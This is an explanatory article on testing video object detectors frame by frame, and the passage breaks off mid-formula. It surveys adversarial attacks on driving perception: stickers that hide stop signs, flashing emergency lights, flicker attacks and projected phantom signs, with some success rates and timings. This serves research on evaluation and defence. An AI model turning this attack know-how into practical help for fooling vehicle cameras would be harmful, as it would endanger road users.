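# Frame-by-frame testing of video detectors, and what it hides

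## What frame-by-frame testing is

Frame-by-frame testing is a way to evaluate video detectors, which are computer-vision models that mark and label objects or content in an image or video and give each finding a confidence score. The tester cuts a video into still frames, runs the detector on each frame as if it were an unrelated photograph, and reports the share of frames on which the detector failed. The method is most common in security research, where researchers deliberately alter a scene, for example by putting a printed sticker on a road sign, and measure how often the detector then fails. They call such alterations adversarial examples.

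A driving system skips some video frames, links its detections over time and acts on them, and its actions change what the camera records next. How well a per-frame score predicts the car's behaviour therefore depends on every step between detection and braking.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour with a camera that records 30 frames a second. The car moves about 45 centimetres between frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed such approaches from 45 metres down to 4 metres. This camera would record about 92 frames over that distance. They put the braking distance at this speed at around 15 metres, so about 67 of the frames would arrive while the car could still stop in time, and the last 25 would arrive too late for it to stop.

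The driving software may pass only every fifth or tenth frame to the detector, to save computing time. A clear example of how a detector processes a frame is YOLO v2, an openly available model that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked with posters and stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLO v2 divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box has a probability that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes, from people to stop signs. The software multiplies the box probability by that of the most likely class and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. A "missed" sign is therefore often one that the model found, but with a score just below the threshold. The threshold varies from test to test. Eykholt and colleagues set it at 10 per cent for YOLO v2, while Faster R-CNN, the second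 detector in their paper, came with a default of 80 per cent.

The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links detections across frames into one object with a position and a velocity. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which the tracker predicts from an object's past motion where it should appear next, matches that prediction with a new detection that overlaps it, and corrects the position and velocity. The tracker also filters out brief errors by accepting an object only after several detections in a row (the hit count) and dropping one only after a longer stretch without a match (the reserved age).

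The planner uses the tracker's list of objects to compute the car's path and speed. Once the stop sign is on that list, the planner plans a stop and a controller applies the brakes. The car slows down, and from then on the camera records different frames than it would have at a steady 30 miles an hour.

A researcher can measure an attack at either end of this chain. An attack succeeds at the component level if the detector's output is wrong, and at the system level if the whole system does something wrong, such as letting the car cross the stop line. Wang and colleagues reviewed the published attacks that hide road objects from a car's camera and found only component-level measurements.

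Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. A hiding attack alters the scene or image so that the detector misses a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. An alteration that makes the detector report a stop sign as a speed-limit sign does both. Eykholt and colleagues tried both kinds of attack. With an altered poster over a real stop sign, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 202 of 236 frames indoors (85.6 per cent) and in 156 of 215 outdoors (72.5 per cent). Stickers on a cupboard and an office wall caused false stop-sign detections in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video.

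These percentages are per-frame success rates: the share of tested frames on which an attack makes the detector fail, whatever the order of the frames. Write m(t) = 1 if the detector fails on frame t and m(t) = 0 if it does not. Over n frames the rate is then

(m(1) + m(2) + … + m(n)) / n.

The formula is easier to misread than it looks, because papers define n differently. Eykholt and colleagues divided by all frames in the video. *DARTS*, a study of altered traffic signs also from 2018, divided only by the frames in which its system detected some sign. If the system detects no sign in a frame, the first method counts that frame as a successful attack, while the second excludes it.

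### Five simplifications in one test

"Frame by frame" usually covers five simplifications. Testers sample only some of the frames, alter each frame on its own, use a detector that processes each frame alone, ignore the order of the results when pooling them, and use recorded video, which cannot react to the system. Each simplification affects the result differently, and a test can include any one of them without the others.

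Testers often sample frames to imitate what a car does. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) analysed every tenth frame of their drive-by videos because, they argued, a vehicle would not have the computing power to classify every frame. They also tried every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change. *GRAPHITE* (2020) also used every tenth frame, and *Rogue Signs* (2018) used every fifth frame of a video at 30 frames a second. Sampling this way loses nothing if the vehicle samples at the same rate, but otherwise the tester has examined a different stream of images from the one the car would use.

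Whether each frame is altered separately depends on how the images are made. In digital tests, software pastes a pattern into each picture and chooses its angle, size and brightness at random each time. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) optimise their patterns this way in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, using photographs of people and random rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise. On a street, the same sticker stays on the same sign from frame to frame, and its apparent size and angle change gradually. Filming a real sticker therefore avoids the simplification of altering each frame separately, even if the rest of the test is crude.

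Whether a detector processes each frame alone depends on its design. In *TYOLOV5*, Duran-Vega, Chang and colleagues (2021) point out that a detector for still images treats each video frame separately and so ignores the information in the sequence. They listed nine earlier studies of handgun detection for surveillance, none of which used that information, and built a version of the YOLOv5 detector that carries features over from one frame to the next. Testing such a detector on isolated frames would disable the part that distinguishes it from a still-image detector.

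Pooling discards the order of the frames, although a tracker's output depends on it. If a detector misses the sign in the first 45 of 90 frames and finds it in the last 45, the per-frame success rate is 50 per cent. The rate is the same if it misses every other frame. But in the first case the tracker gets no detection of the sign for a second and a half, while in the second it gets a fresh one fifteen times a second.

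Finally, the recording has a fixed number of frames at each distance from the sign, set by the speed of the car that filmed it. A car that has begun to brake records more frames of the sign per metre of road. Only a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what its camera records next, can reproduce this.

Studies combine these choices in different ways. For *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues filmed printed signs from a moving car and ran their detector on every frame. They did not sample frames or alter them one by one, but they did pool the results from a fixed recording. Wang and colleagues measured how often a detector found an altered sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then had a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller drive towards the sign while software randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. This test was closed-loop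 and preserved the way detection changes with distance, but it lost the order of hits and misses within each range because it replaced them with independent random draws.

Running a detector frame by frame is not in itself a fault, because a single-image detector computes its output for each frame from that frame alone, both in the laboratory and on the road. If the tester uses the same frames, resolution and threshold as the vehicle, the ordered list of outputs, with boxes and confidence scores, is exactly what the tracker would have received for that recording. Anyone can feed that list to a tracker afterwards. The tester loses information by replacing the list with its average.

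### Why the practice is common

Researchers test frame by frame mostly because it is convenient. Large collections of labelled photographs are free to download, and so are detectors already trained on them. Chen and colleagues took their detector from a public library of models. It had been trained on everyday photographs with 80 classes of object, and they conceded that a safety-critical system would have little need to detect sports balls. Frames are also easy to collect. Eykholt and colleagues got more than 200 test images per condition from a few seconds of video, without needing an automated car or a closed road.

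The more respectable reason for testing frame by frame is that it makes results comparable. A new pattern has to beat older ones on the same measure, so researchers keep using old measures and old models. In November 2025, Bagley and colleagues still used YOLO v2, a detector from 2016, specifically so that others could compare the results. Shared scores also make replication possible. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and repeated the outdoor test, their per-frame success rate was 61.0 per cent, against 63.5 per cent in the original. That is good agreement for two sets of stickers, two cameras and two roads. A system-level result would be much harder to repeat because it depends on a particular tracker and a particular car.

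### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

The habit of counting frames comes partly from an argument between two research teams over whether altered stop signs threaten automated cars at all. The models involved are long out of date, but the way the teams framed the argument has lasted better.

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an altered sign fools a detector only from certain distances and angles. Because an approaching car passes through many of both, they expected the detector to read the sign correctly in most frames, so a "simple rolling majority voting algorithm" would give the right answer. They mounted a camera on a windscreen, ran YOLO at two frames a second and drove towards altered signs several times. In one case, the detector mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in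 all the others.

The evidence was weaker than the title implies. At that rate, two neighbouring frames span about a second of driving, which would fill about 30 frames of ordinary video. The accompanying tests with small printed signs only weakly support the claim about distance. One kind of alteration cut detection to 45 per cent of the normal rate at half a metre and had almost no effect at a metre and a half, but at that longer distance the detector found only 28 per cent of the unaltered signs. The team also admitted that its method of attacking the detector was not ideal.

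Eykholt and colleagues took the other side in a 2017 paper, which appeared the same month and which they later revised. They designed their alterations to survive changes of distance and angle, and filmed a stop sign from a car, from about 250 feet away until the car had passed it. They reported that black and white stickers caused the sign to be misclassified as a 45-mile speed-limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. Both sides assumed that a vehicle would take a majority vote over several frames, so they disagreed about whether an attacker could spoil more than half of those frames.

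The two teams turned out to have tested different things. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign out of each frame by hand and given the crop to a classifier, which names what is in a picture but does not have to find it. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the other team's videos and found that both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). They argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern shifts around inside them. They added that detectors might still prove vulnerable, but that nobody had yet shown it.

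In December 2017, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues) presented stickers that kept YOLO from detecting a stop sign until the camera was close to it. The paper remarks that a car that detects a stop sign from a few feet away probably cannot brake in time. This was a better argument than any percentage because it concerned which frames fail. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had been sceptical, changed their position the same month. Their paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported physical objects that defeated detectors, though the method needed large alterations. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), also notes that the sign needs large visible changes.

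The following year, Chen and colleagues set a real stop sign beside an altered one in a car park and drove towards them at 5 to 15 miles an hour. Over three videos with three different alterations, 1,217 frames in all, Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame and recognised the altered one in only one. But the success was specific to the model. Most of the other detectors they tried found the stop sign in most of their still photographs of the altered signs. Similarly, the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues hid a sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5 per cent of outdoor frames, but from Faster R-CNN in only 18.9 per cent.

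The two teams' positions on the wider question had hardly changed. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that YOLO v2 recognised the sign in some frames, but answered that a real system would generally go by the majority of frames. They called the effect on a full control pipeline an open question. Neither team had added a voting rule or a tracker to its detector. The trackers that Jia and colleagues described a year later count how many frames in a row contain the object, and how many in a row do not, instead of taking a majority vote.

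## When testing on single frames is a justified control

In the stop-sign dispute, both teams used frame counts to argue about what a car would do, though frame counts can be a poor guide to that. For other purposes, frame-by-frame testing is sound and sometimes the best method. Running a detector on a fixed set of frames rules out the tracker, the planner and the car's movement as causes of the result. This is a control, meaning that the tester holds everything constant except the thing being studied. Whether it is a good control depends on how the deployed system works and what the tester wants to find out.

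### Four legitimate uses

Testing on single frames is most simply justified when the deployed system also processes each frame separately. Some cameras, for example, take one picture when a gate opens, run a detector on it and keep nothing for the next picture. Ignoring the order of the frames then loses nothing, and the per-frame success rate estimates how often an attack defeats the system. But a rule that combines several frames is easy to overlook because it is often outside the detector. Suppose the software takes ten pictures of each visitor and raises an alarm if it finds a weapon in any of them. An attack that hides the weapon in nine pictures has a per-frame success rate of 90 per cent but does not prevent the alarm.

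Testers may also want to know which component fails. If a collision-warning system does not report another aircraft, the detector may have missed it, or the tracker may have dropped it after the detector found it. An engineer who tests only the two together sees the final error but not its source, and a good tracker can hide a decline in the detector's performance. Aviation Today (2021) described such a system from the company Daedalean, in which a neural network that finds other aircraft is followed by a tracking and filtering stage. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by Daedalean and the European aviation regulator EASA, has separate sections on assuring the network and on integrating it with filtering and tracking. Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) makes a similar division for a system that guides aircraft to a runway.

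Onal and Chen (2026), in *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, used single frames this way to compare detectors that find bees, bumblebees, hoverflies and moths in farmland video. They scored each detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately. When they raised one detector's input resolution from 1,120 to 1,344 pixels, with other settings unchanged, its score on a hidden test set rose from 0.379 to 0.405. No tracker was running, so the gain came from the detector, but they trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of it.

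A third reason is that the deployed model is closed, so researchers have to test open detectors instead. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) did this in *PaniCar* to study how flashing emergency lights affect the detection of cars, and warned that Tesla's own software might behave differently. Open detectors can show that an effect is possible, and if several with different designs fail in the same way, a closed one is more likely to fail too, but they cannot show how often it would fail. The stop-sign stickers worked far better against YOLO v2 than against Faster R-CNN, and a tester with only one of these detectors could not have known whether it was the one closer to the software in a car. A closed detector also does not justify leaving out the tracker, because open trackers are available.

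Finally, frame-by-frame testing can be the first half of a longer test, if the tester then feeds the outputs, in order, to the real tracker or the real confirmation rule, which accepts a detection only after it has occurred in enough frames. The outputs have to include everything the later stage would have received, which can include boxes with very low scores, because some trackers use boxes that the detector's final threshold would remove.

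Onal and Chen ran such a test on data in which each labelled frame comes with the five frames before it. They ran the detector on all six frames separately and linked the boxes from frame to frame by position, size and shape. They included boxes with scores as low as 0.001 in the linking, but required 0.01 for the final output. They tried several ways of using an insect's history, such as averaging its scores, raising its score towards its earlier maximum, or recovering a weak detection in the labelled frame. None improved on the single-frame detector's score of 0.8866. The best scored 0.8863 and more than doubled the number of detections, from 17,637 to 36,174.

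The results for hoverflies, which the detector tended to label as bees, suggest why. Of 95 hoverflies in the validation images, the detector got 79 right in the labelled frame. Only one of the other 16 had a correct detection in the earlier frames that could have repaired the error. A later stage that receives only boxes and scores cannot recover a label that the detector never produced, so in a case like this the single-frame score is a good guide to how well the whole chain performs.

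That conclusion needs a large caveat because Onal and Chen had trained the detector on the validation images, as they acknowledge. It scored 0.887 on those images but 0.405 on the hidden test set. The detector therefore made unusually few errors on the validation images for the temporal stage to correct, and the history might help more on unfamiliar video. Onal and Chen also note that their result does not cover networks that combine frames internally.

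### What a null result shows

Frame-by-frame testing gives its strongest evidence when altering a video doesn't change the detector's output. If a detector produces the same boxes, labels and scores on every frame of a clean video and an altered copy, any later stage that receives only these outputs must behave as it would on the clean video.

The proof is short. Write d(t) for the detector's complete output on frame t and s(t) for the state of the tracker after that frame. The tracker computes its new state from its previous one and the latest output:

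s(t) = F(s(t − 1), d(t)).

If the tracker starts both videos in the same state and receives equal outputs at each frame, its state after every frame is the same in both. The planner then receives the same list of objects throughout and computes the same path.

The tester does not need to know F, because the argument holds for any tracker or confirmation rule that always gives the same result for the same input, including one that a manufacturer keeps secret. But if the outputs differ, the consequences depend entirely on F, and one tracker may keep following the object despite a difference that makes another lose it.

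The argument requires equal outputs, a much stronger condition than a per-frame success rate of zero. If an alteration shifts the box around a stationary sign sideways by three pixels per frame, the detector still finds the sign every time, but at 30 frames a second a tracker may estimate that the sign is moving at 90 pixels a second. Similarly, a drop in score from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the detection in place if the threshold is 0.5, but a tracker that weights detections by their scores will treat it differently.

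The later stage must also have no access to the image except through the detector's outputs. Some trackers compare the pixels inside two boxes to decide whether they contain the same object. An alteration could change those pixels without changing the box, and the tracker might then lose the object even though the detector's outputs are identical.

Exact equality is realistic only in digital tests, where software adds the alteration to a copy of the same recording. With a real sticker, the tester has to drive past the sign twice, and the light and the car's position will differ a little between drives. It is best to compare the altered drive with several clean ones, which show how much the outputs vary without an attack. If the outputs from the altered drive fall within that range, the tester has good evidence, but not proof, that the sticker does little. Even a tiny difference between drives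 can matter, because with a threshold of 0.5 the tracker receives a detection that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49.

Small differences matter even more once the system's actions affect what its camera records. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, using three neural networks that steer a car directly from camera images. They gave the networks fixed image sequences and averaged the difference between the predicted and the correct steering angle. Then they let the networks steer a simulated car and measured how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. Large average errors on the fixed sequences always led to severe safety violations in the simulator, but many violations also occurred where the average error had been small.

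*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the study, explains why. A small steering error moves the car slightly, the next image comes from a slightly wrong position, and the errors add up until the car leaves its lane. Whenever the two tests disagreed in that version, the test on fixed images gave the more favourable result. Ul Haq and colleagues also searched their data for conditions, such as types of road or weather, under which that test could replace the simulator. They found none under which the two agreed with a probability above 71 per cent.

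These networks had no tracker to filter out brief errors, so the size of the gap does not apply to stop-sign detection. The study does show that when a system controls its own camera, "nearly the same output" is a much weaker finding than "the same output".

A null result also applies only to the recording that produced it. The same sticker may work at dusk, at another angle or against another detector. Even for the same road and weather, the result carries over to driving only if the recording follows the path the system would have driven by itself. Then identical outputs lead to identical actions, and the car stays on that path. But if a human driver made the recording and braked earlier than the system would have, the system would soon reach positions the recording does not contain.

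### Checking whether a model uses earlier frames

The null argument fails altogether if the tester isolates frames for a network that combines them, because the outputs in the test are not those the network would produce in use. The design documents may show whether the network combines frames. If they are unavailable but the tester can run the model, the tester can check directly by keeping the current frame fixed and changing the ones before it. A single-frame detector will return exactly the same boxes and scores. The tester must not restart the model between frames, since that would erase any memory of earlier frames.

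If the output changes, the next step is to measure how much the model depends on the earlier frames. To test this, Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preservation over Processing*, disturbed short clips in seven ways. They masked the first part of the clip, every second frame, the last frame, or everything but the last frame, replacing the masked frames with the dataset's average colour. They also shuffled frames, replaced some with copies of the previous frame, and reduced the resolution of the middle of the clip. For each disturbance, they subtracted the model's score on the original clip from its score on the disturbed one.

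Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues compared two detectors built on YOLOv8. One stacks the frames of a clip as if they were extra colour channels. The other is a 3D network whose filters span neighbouring frames. The detectors marked actions and objects in clips of kidney transplants, and located the joints of dairy cows in clips from farms. Each clip covered about two seconds, and the correct answer always referred to the last frame. The table gives the mean average precision they measured.

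| Change to the clip | Surgery, stacked | Surgery, 3D | Cows, stacked | Cows, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| First 80% masked | 0.796 | 0.798 | 0.182 | 0.432 |
| Every second frame masked | 0.765 | 0.849 | 0.320 | 0.399 |
| Last frame masked | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| All but last frame masked | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| All frames shuffled | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.483 | 0.560 |
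| All but last frame shuffled | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Every third frame a copy | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Middle 60% at one-eighth resolution | 0.867 | 0.850 | 0.943 | 0.372 |

In the surgical clips, most of the useful information is in the last frame. Both models kept almost nine-tenths of their score with that frame alone, and shuffling the others made almost no difference. A test on isolated frames would underestimate their accuracy by about 0.1, which may be acceptable for a rough comparison.

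Single-frame testing would be badly misleading for the cows. The 3D model scored 0.880 without the frame it was supposed to analyse and only 0.390 with that frame alone. Lowering the resolution in the middle of the clip cut its score from 0.960 to 0.372 even though the last frame was intact, a weakness that no test of the last frame could reveal. An attacker could therefore target a network with memory by altering only the earlier frames.

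The stacked model's score of zero on the cows is harder to interpret. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues conclude that this model depends mainly on the last frame, but if so, it should have done reasonably well with that frame alone. The masking itself probably disrupts the model, because 19 frames of flat colour are unlike anything in its training data. The researchers chose the average colour to reduce this problem, which black or grey frames also cause, but evidently did not eliminate it. Repeating the last frame in all 20 positions would be a useful check, because it removes all motion without introducing artificial images.

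The method also does not suit every detector. Some pass the current frame to a separate branch of the network, and masking the frame in the clip does not hide it from that branch.

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in words. They do not return boxes that a tester can easily compare, so they need a different check. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) introduced such a check, the TimeCatch benchmark, in *What's the Catch?*. They took sequences of four to eight frames, swapped two neighbouring frames in some of them, and asked the model whether a swap had occurred. As a control, they replaced one frame with random noise and asked whether a frame was corrupted. A model that passes the control but fails on swaps can evidently process the images but does not detect the error in their order.

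Five small open models, of up to about 8 billion parameters, did roughly that. The best of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised the noise correctly in 93 to 99.6 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, but the swaps in only 52 to 57 per cent, where guessing gives 50. People got 75 to 92 per cent on a sample of the swap questions. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas concede that the comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a frame of pure noise is far easier to notice than two frames in the wrong order.

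The weakness also varies with model size, input and training. Larger models in the same family did better, and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 17 points on diving videos when the researchers removed the written scene description. Extra training on swapped frames raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score from 50 to 97 per cent on new sequences of the same synthetic kind, but only from 50 to 53 per cent on driving scenes.

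A model's poor score on TimeCatch does not justify testing it on single frames. A model can ignore the order of the frames and still combine what they contain, for example by recognizing a banned symbol split across two frames. The tester could then shuffle the frames without much loss, but testing each frame alone would miss what the model detects by combining them.

Some years earlier, research on action recognition, in which a model names the activity in a video, had found a similar insensitivity to frame order. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took 1,900 videos that four models all classified correctly. They replaced every frame of each video with copies of a single one, so that nothing moved. The models still classified 62 to 69 per cent correctly, and did better when all the frames were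 kept but shuffled. A horse and a stable are enough to identify riding without any motion. Shuffling did far more damage with a video of someone eating crisps in front of a plain wooden wall, which contains fewer such clues.

Hwang and colleagues found that testers cannot safely ignore frame order when attacking these models. They added faint digital noise that was computed to work across the whole video sequence, and accuracy fell to between 0.3 and 8.3 per cent. When they shuffled the attacked frames, accuracy rose above 50 per cent for three of the four models. With copies of a single attacked frame, it was between 46 and 61 per cent for all four. A tester who used only isolated or shuffled frames would have judged the attack fairly weak. A probe on clean video shows how a model normally reaches its answers, but not which frames an attacker can exploit, so the tester also has to run the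 attacked video in its original order.

### A worked decision for two systems

Suppose a warehouse camera takes one picture whenever a door opens, runs a handgun detector on it and alerts a guard if the score passes a threshold. The manufacturer confirms that the software keeps nothing from one picture to the next. Single frames are then the right test, provided they come from the same camera at the same resolution, are captured when the door opens, and are judged against the same threshold.

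The tester should collect the frames from separate visits. A hundred neighbouring frames from one video are nearly the same picture, so they don't count as a hundred trials. If the detector misses an altered gun in 30 of 100 visits, the guard will receive no alert on roughly 30 per cent of such visits, give or take about nine percentage points. The tester also needs the miss rate for unaltered guns. If the detector misses 10 of 100 of those, the alteration accounts for only about 20 of the 30 points. If the manufacturer later requires a detection in two pictures out of three before alerting the guard, the per-frame figure will no longer be enough to estimate how often the guard gets no alert.

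To test whether a sticker hides a stop sign from a car with a detector, a tracker and a planner, the tester first checks whether the detector's output for a frame depends on earlier frames. If it does, the tester has to run the video through the detector in order, with the detector's memory intact. If it doesn't, the tester can process the frames one by one, but should use every frame the car would use and save the boxes and scores in sequence.

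The tester then compares these outputs with those from clean video. If they are identical and the later stages receive nothing else from the camera, the sticker has no effect on that approach to the sign, and the tester can stop. If they differ, even with a per-frame success rate of zero, the tester replays both sets of outputs through the car's own tracker, with its actual hit count and reserved age. The tracker may still give the planner the same objects at the same positions and velocities. If it does not, the tester needs a closed-loop test to find out whether the car still stops at the line.

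## How frames are captured, sampled and altered

The stop-sign procedure works only if the test frames match the ones the car's camera would have sent to its detector. They may differ if the light changes between frames, the tester skips the frames that matter, or software adds an attack to each frame in a way that no sticker on a real sign could reproduce.

### Flashing lights and the confidence score

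Feldman and colleagues studied flashing emergency lights because Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. Earlier research on lens flare, the haze and streaks that a bright light causes inside a lens, had focused on the quality of single images and on street lamps, which do not flash.

Researchers mounted red and blue emergency lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the rest. The researchers split the video into frames, ran four open detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on each frame, and plotted each detector's confidence score for the car over time. The scores stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. After the lights came on, all four detectors' scores fluctuated, and those of YOLOv9,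 SSD and Faster R-CNN at times fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD scored the car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

Other cameras gave similar results. The team filmed a car with blue lights through seven commercial driver-assistance cameras: the Tesla's, one from an unnamed manufacturer, and five from simpler warning systems. In most of the recordings, SSD's confidence was steadier with the lights off and dropped below 0.4 with them on.

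The effect of the lights depended on their colour and on how dark it was. With a blue set, Faster R-CNN detected the car in 90 per cent of frames, even at a threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue set, it scored the car below 0.4 in 20 per cent of frames. The effect was much stronger in the dark. In recordings made with a phone, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. A tester who used only the blue lights, or filmed only by day, could easily have reported that emergency lights have little effect on detection.

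The timing of the dips links them to the lights. Feldman and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into the frequencies it contains, to each detector's confidence scores. With the lights on, the scores from all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second, which disappeared when the lights were off. A light sensor pointed at the lamps in a laboratory recorded a peak at the same frequency.

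In most respects this was frame-by-frame testing, but the researchers kept the scores in order. This let them see that confidence rose and fell at the frequency of the lamps. If they had pooled the scores, they would have found only that the detectors did worse with the lights on, which general glare could have explained.

At 1.3 cycles a second, one cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, or 18 frames at 24 frames a second. If the confidence score stays below the threshold for half of each cycle, a tracker gets nine frames without a detection, then nine with one. To test whether trackers could bridge such gaps, Feldman and colleagues added two widely used ones, OC-SORT and DeepSORT, to Faster R-CNN, and tried a third, ByteTrack, in an appendix. The confidence scores swung as much as before, and the team concluded that tracking does not compensate for the lights.

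The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the team judged the trackers by confidence scores. A tracker can keep a car on its list even when the car's score is low, and the planner would then still brake for it. A better measure would have been how often the trackers dropped the car and for how long.

The study also does not establish why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues used open detectors as stand-ins for Tesla's own and had no access to footage from the crashes. They note that investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause, and that it is still unexplained why the cars' radar did not prevent the collisions. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. This makes their explanation more plausible but does not confirm it for any particular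 crash.

Their proposed remedy also works one frame at a time. They trained a network to remove the flare from each image and retrained the detector on pictures with artificial emergency lights. On YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, the share of detections with a score above 0.5 rose from 51 to 100 per cent for YOLOv3 and from 71 to 95 per cent for Faster R-CNN, but only from 47 to 56 per cent for SSD. The researchers pooled the frames in this test, so it is unclear whether SSD's remaining low scores occur in long runs or are scattered through the video.

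### Flicker that single frames do not reveal

Emergency lights spoil individual frames, so a detector can fail even when tested on one of those frames alone. Light can also mislead a video network while leaving every frame looking normal. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021) showed this in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* with I3D, an action-recognition network that processes 90 frames together.

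Their attack adds the same colour shift to every pixel of a frame and changes the shift from one frame to the next. If x(t) is the original frame, the altered one is

x′(t) = x(t) + c(t),

where c(t) consists of just three numbers, for red, green and blue. The whole attack on a 90-frame clip is therefore a list of 270 numbers. It draws no pattern on the picture. The researchers computed the list with full access to the network, and penalised large shifts and abrupt changes so that people would be less likely to notice the flicker.

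A separate flicker computed for each video made I3D misclassify every one, with an average shift of only about 1 per cent of the full brightness range. A single flicker for all videos worked on 93 per cent of them, but needed an average shift of 15.5 per cent. Both versions have to start at the same moment as the clip I3D analyses, which someone controlling a lamp could rarely arrange. A version that can start at any moment worked on 83.1 per cent, with a shift of 18 per cent. These figures come from digital tests on videos that I3D had classified correctly before the attack. The team also demonstrated the effect in a real scene with a coloured LED bulb.

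A tester who cut one of these videos into stills would get ordinary pictures with a slight tint, like pictures taken as the light in a room changes. A model for still images would probably label most of them correctly, and in this case keeping the frames' scores in order would not reveal the attack.

### Images that last a fraction of a second

Some attacks are easy to see in a frame but appear in very few frames. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested appearing attacks they call split-second phantoms, in which a projector or advertising screen briefly shows a picture of a sign or person. When the researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a roadside screen, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers, issued false notifications in similar tests.

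To measure how long a phantom has to last, Nassi and colleagues showed the Tesla a projected stop sign for between one frame and one second of a 24-frame-per-second video. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. Published accounts differ on the shortest time that worked. The team's project page gives 125 milliseconds for the sign that stopped the Tesla, but the security company Kaspersky, in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, attributes that figure to the Mobileye system and gives about 400 milliseconds for the Tesla. Kaspersky's version fits the projection test better.

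Either way, the image lasts less than half a second, so a test that samples too few frames may not include it. Longer projections avoid this problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector displayed false lane markings on a test track for eight seconds. A tester who examined one frame a second would still see them in about eight frames.

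### Stripes from a rolling shutter

A camera can also record a pattern that people at the scene do not see. Many digital cameras use CMOS sensors with a rolling shutter, which captures an image line by line instead of all at once. If a lamp flickers very fast, it may be bright while the sensor captures some lines and dark during others. The picture then has stripes across it, although a person nearby sees steady light.

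*Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used this effect to make image classifiers give a particular wrong answer. Single-frame testing suits this attack well because the flicker had to produce its whole effect within one image. But the frames have to come from a camera with the same kind of shutter and similar timing. A camera that captures all lines at once will not record the stripes, so a result of "no effect" will apply only to that camera.

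On the road, an attack may have to fool several frames in the same way. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an LED that lights a traffic sign so that the car's camera records coloured stripes on it. The attack misleads the car only if its recognition system misreads the sign the same way in enough consecutive frames. If the LED's flicker and the camera's shutter are slightly out of sync, the stripes move up or down the sign from frame to frame and the readings vary.

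The usual per-frame score does not measure whether the same wrong label lasts from one frame to the next. Suppose the system reads a stop sign as a different wrong sign in each of four frames. If any wrong answer counts, the attack's success rate is 100 per cent, yet no wrong sign lasts for two frames. The tester has to record which wrong label the system gave, as well as whether it was wrong.

### Sampling a light that flashes

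When a camera films a flickering lamp, stripes can move across the video because the camera takes pictures at regular intervals and the lamp flickers at a slightly different rate. The same mismatch can ruin a test when the tester keeps only some of the frames.

Suppose a light flashes twice a second, on for a quarter of a second and off for a quarter, and a detector misses the car whenever the light is on, which is half the time. If the tester examines one frame a second, the light completes two full cycles between samples, so every sample falls at the same point in the cycle. The measured loss is then 100 per cent if the first sample falls while the light is on and 0 per cent if it falls while the light is off, however long the tester films.

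In general, if a light flashes f times a second and the tester samples every Δ seconds, the light advances by

f × Δ

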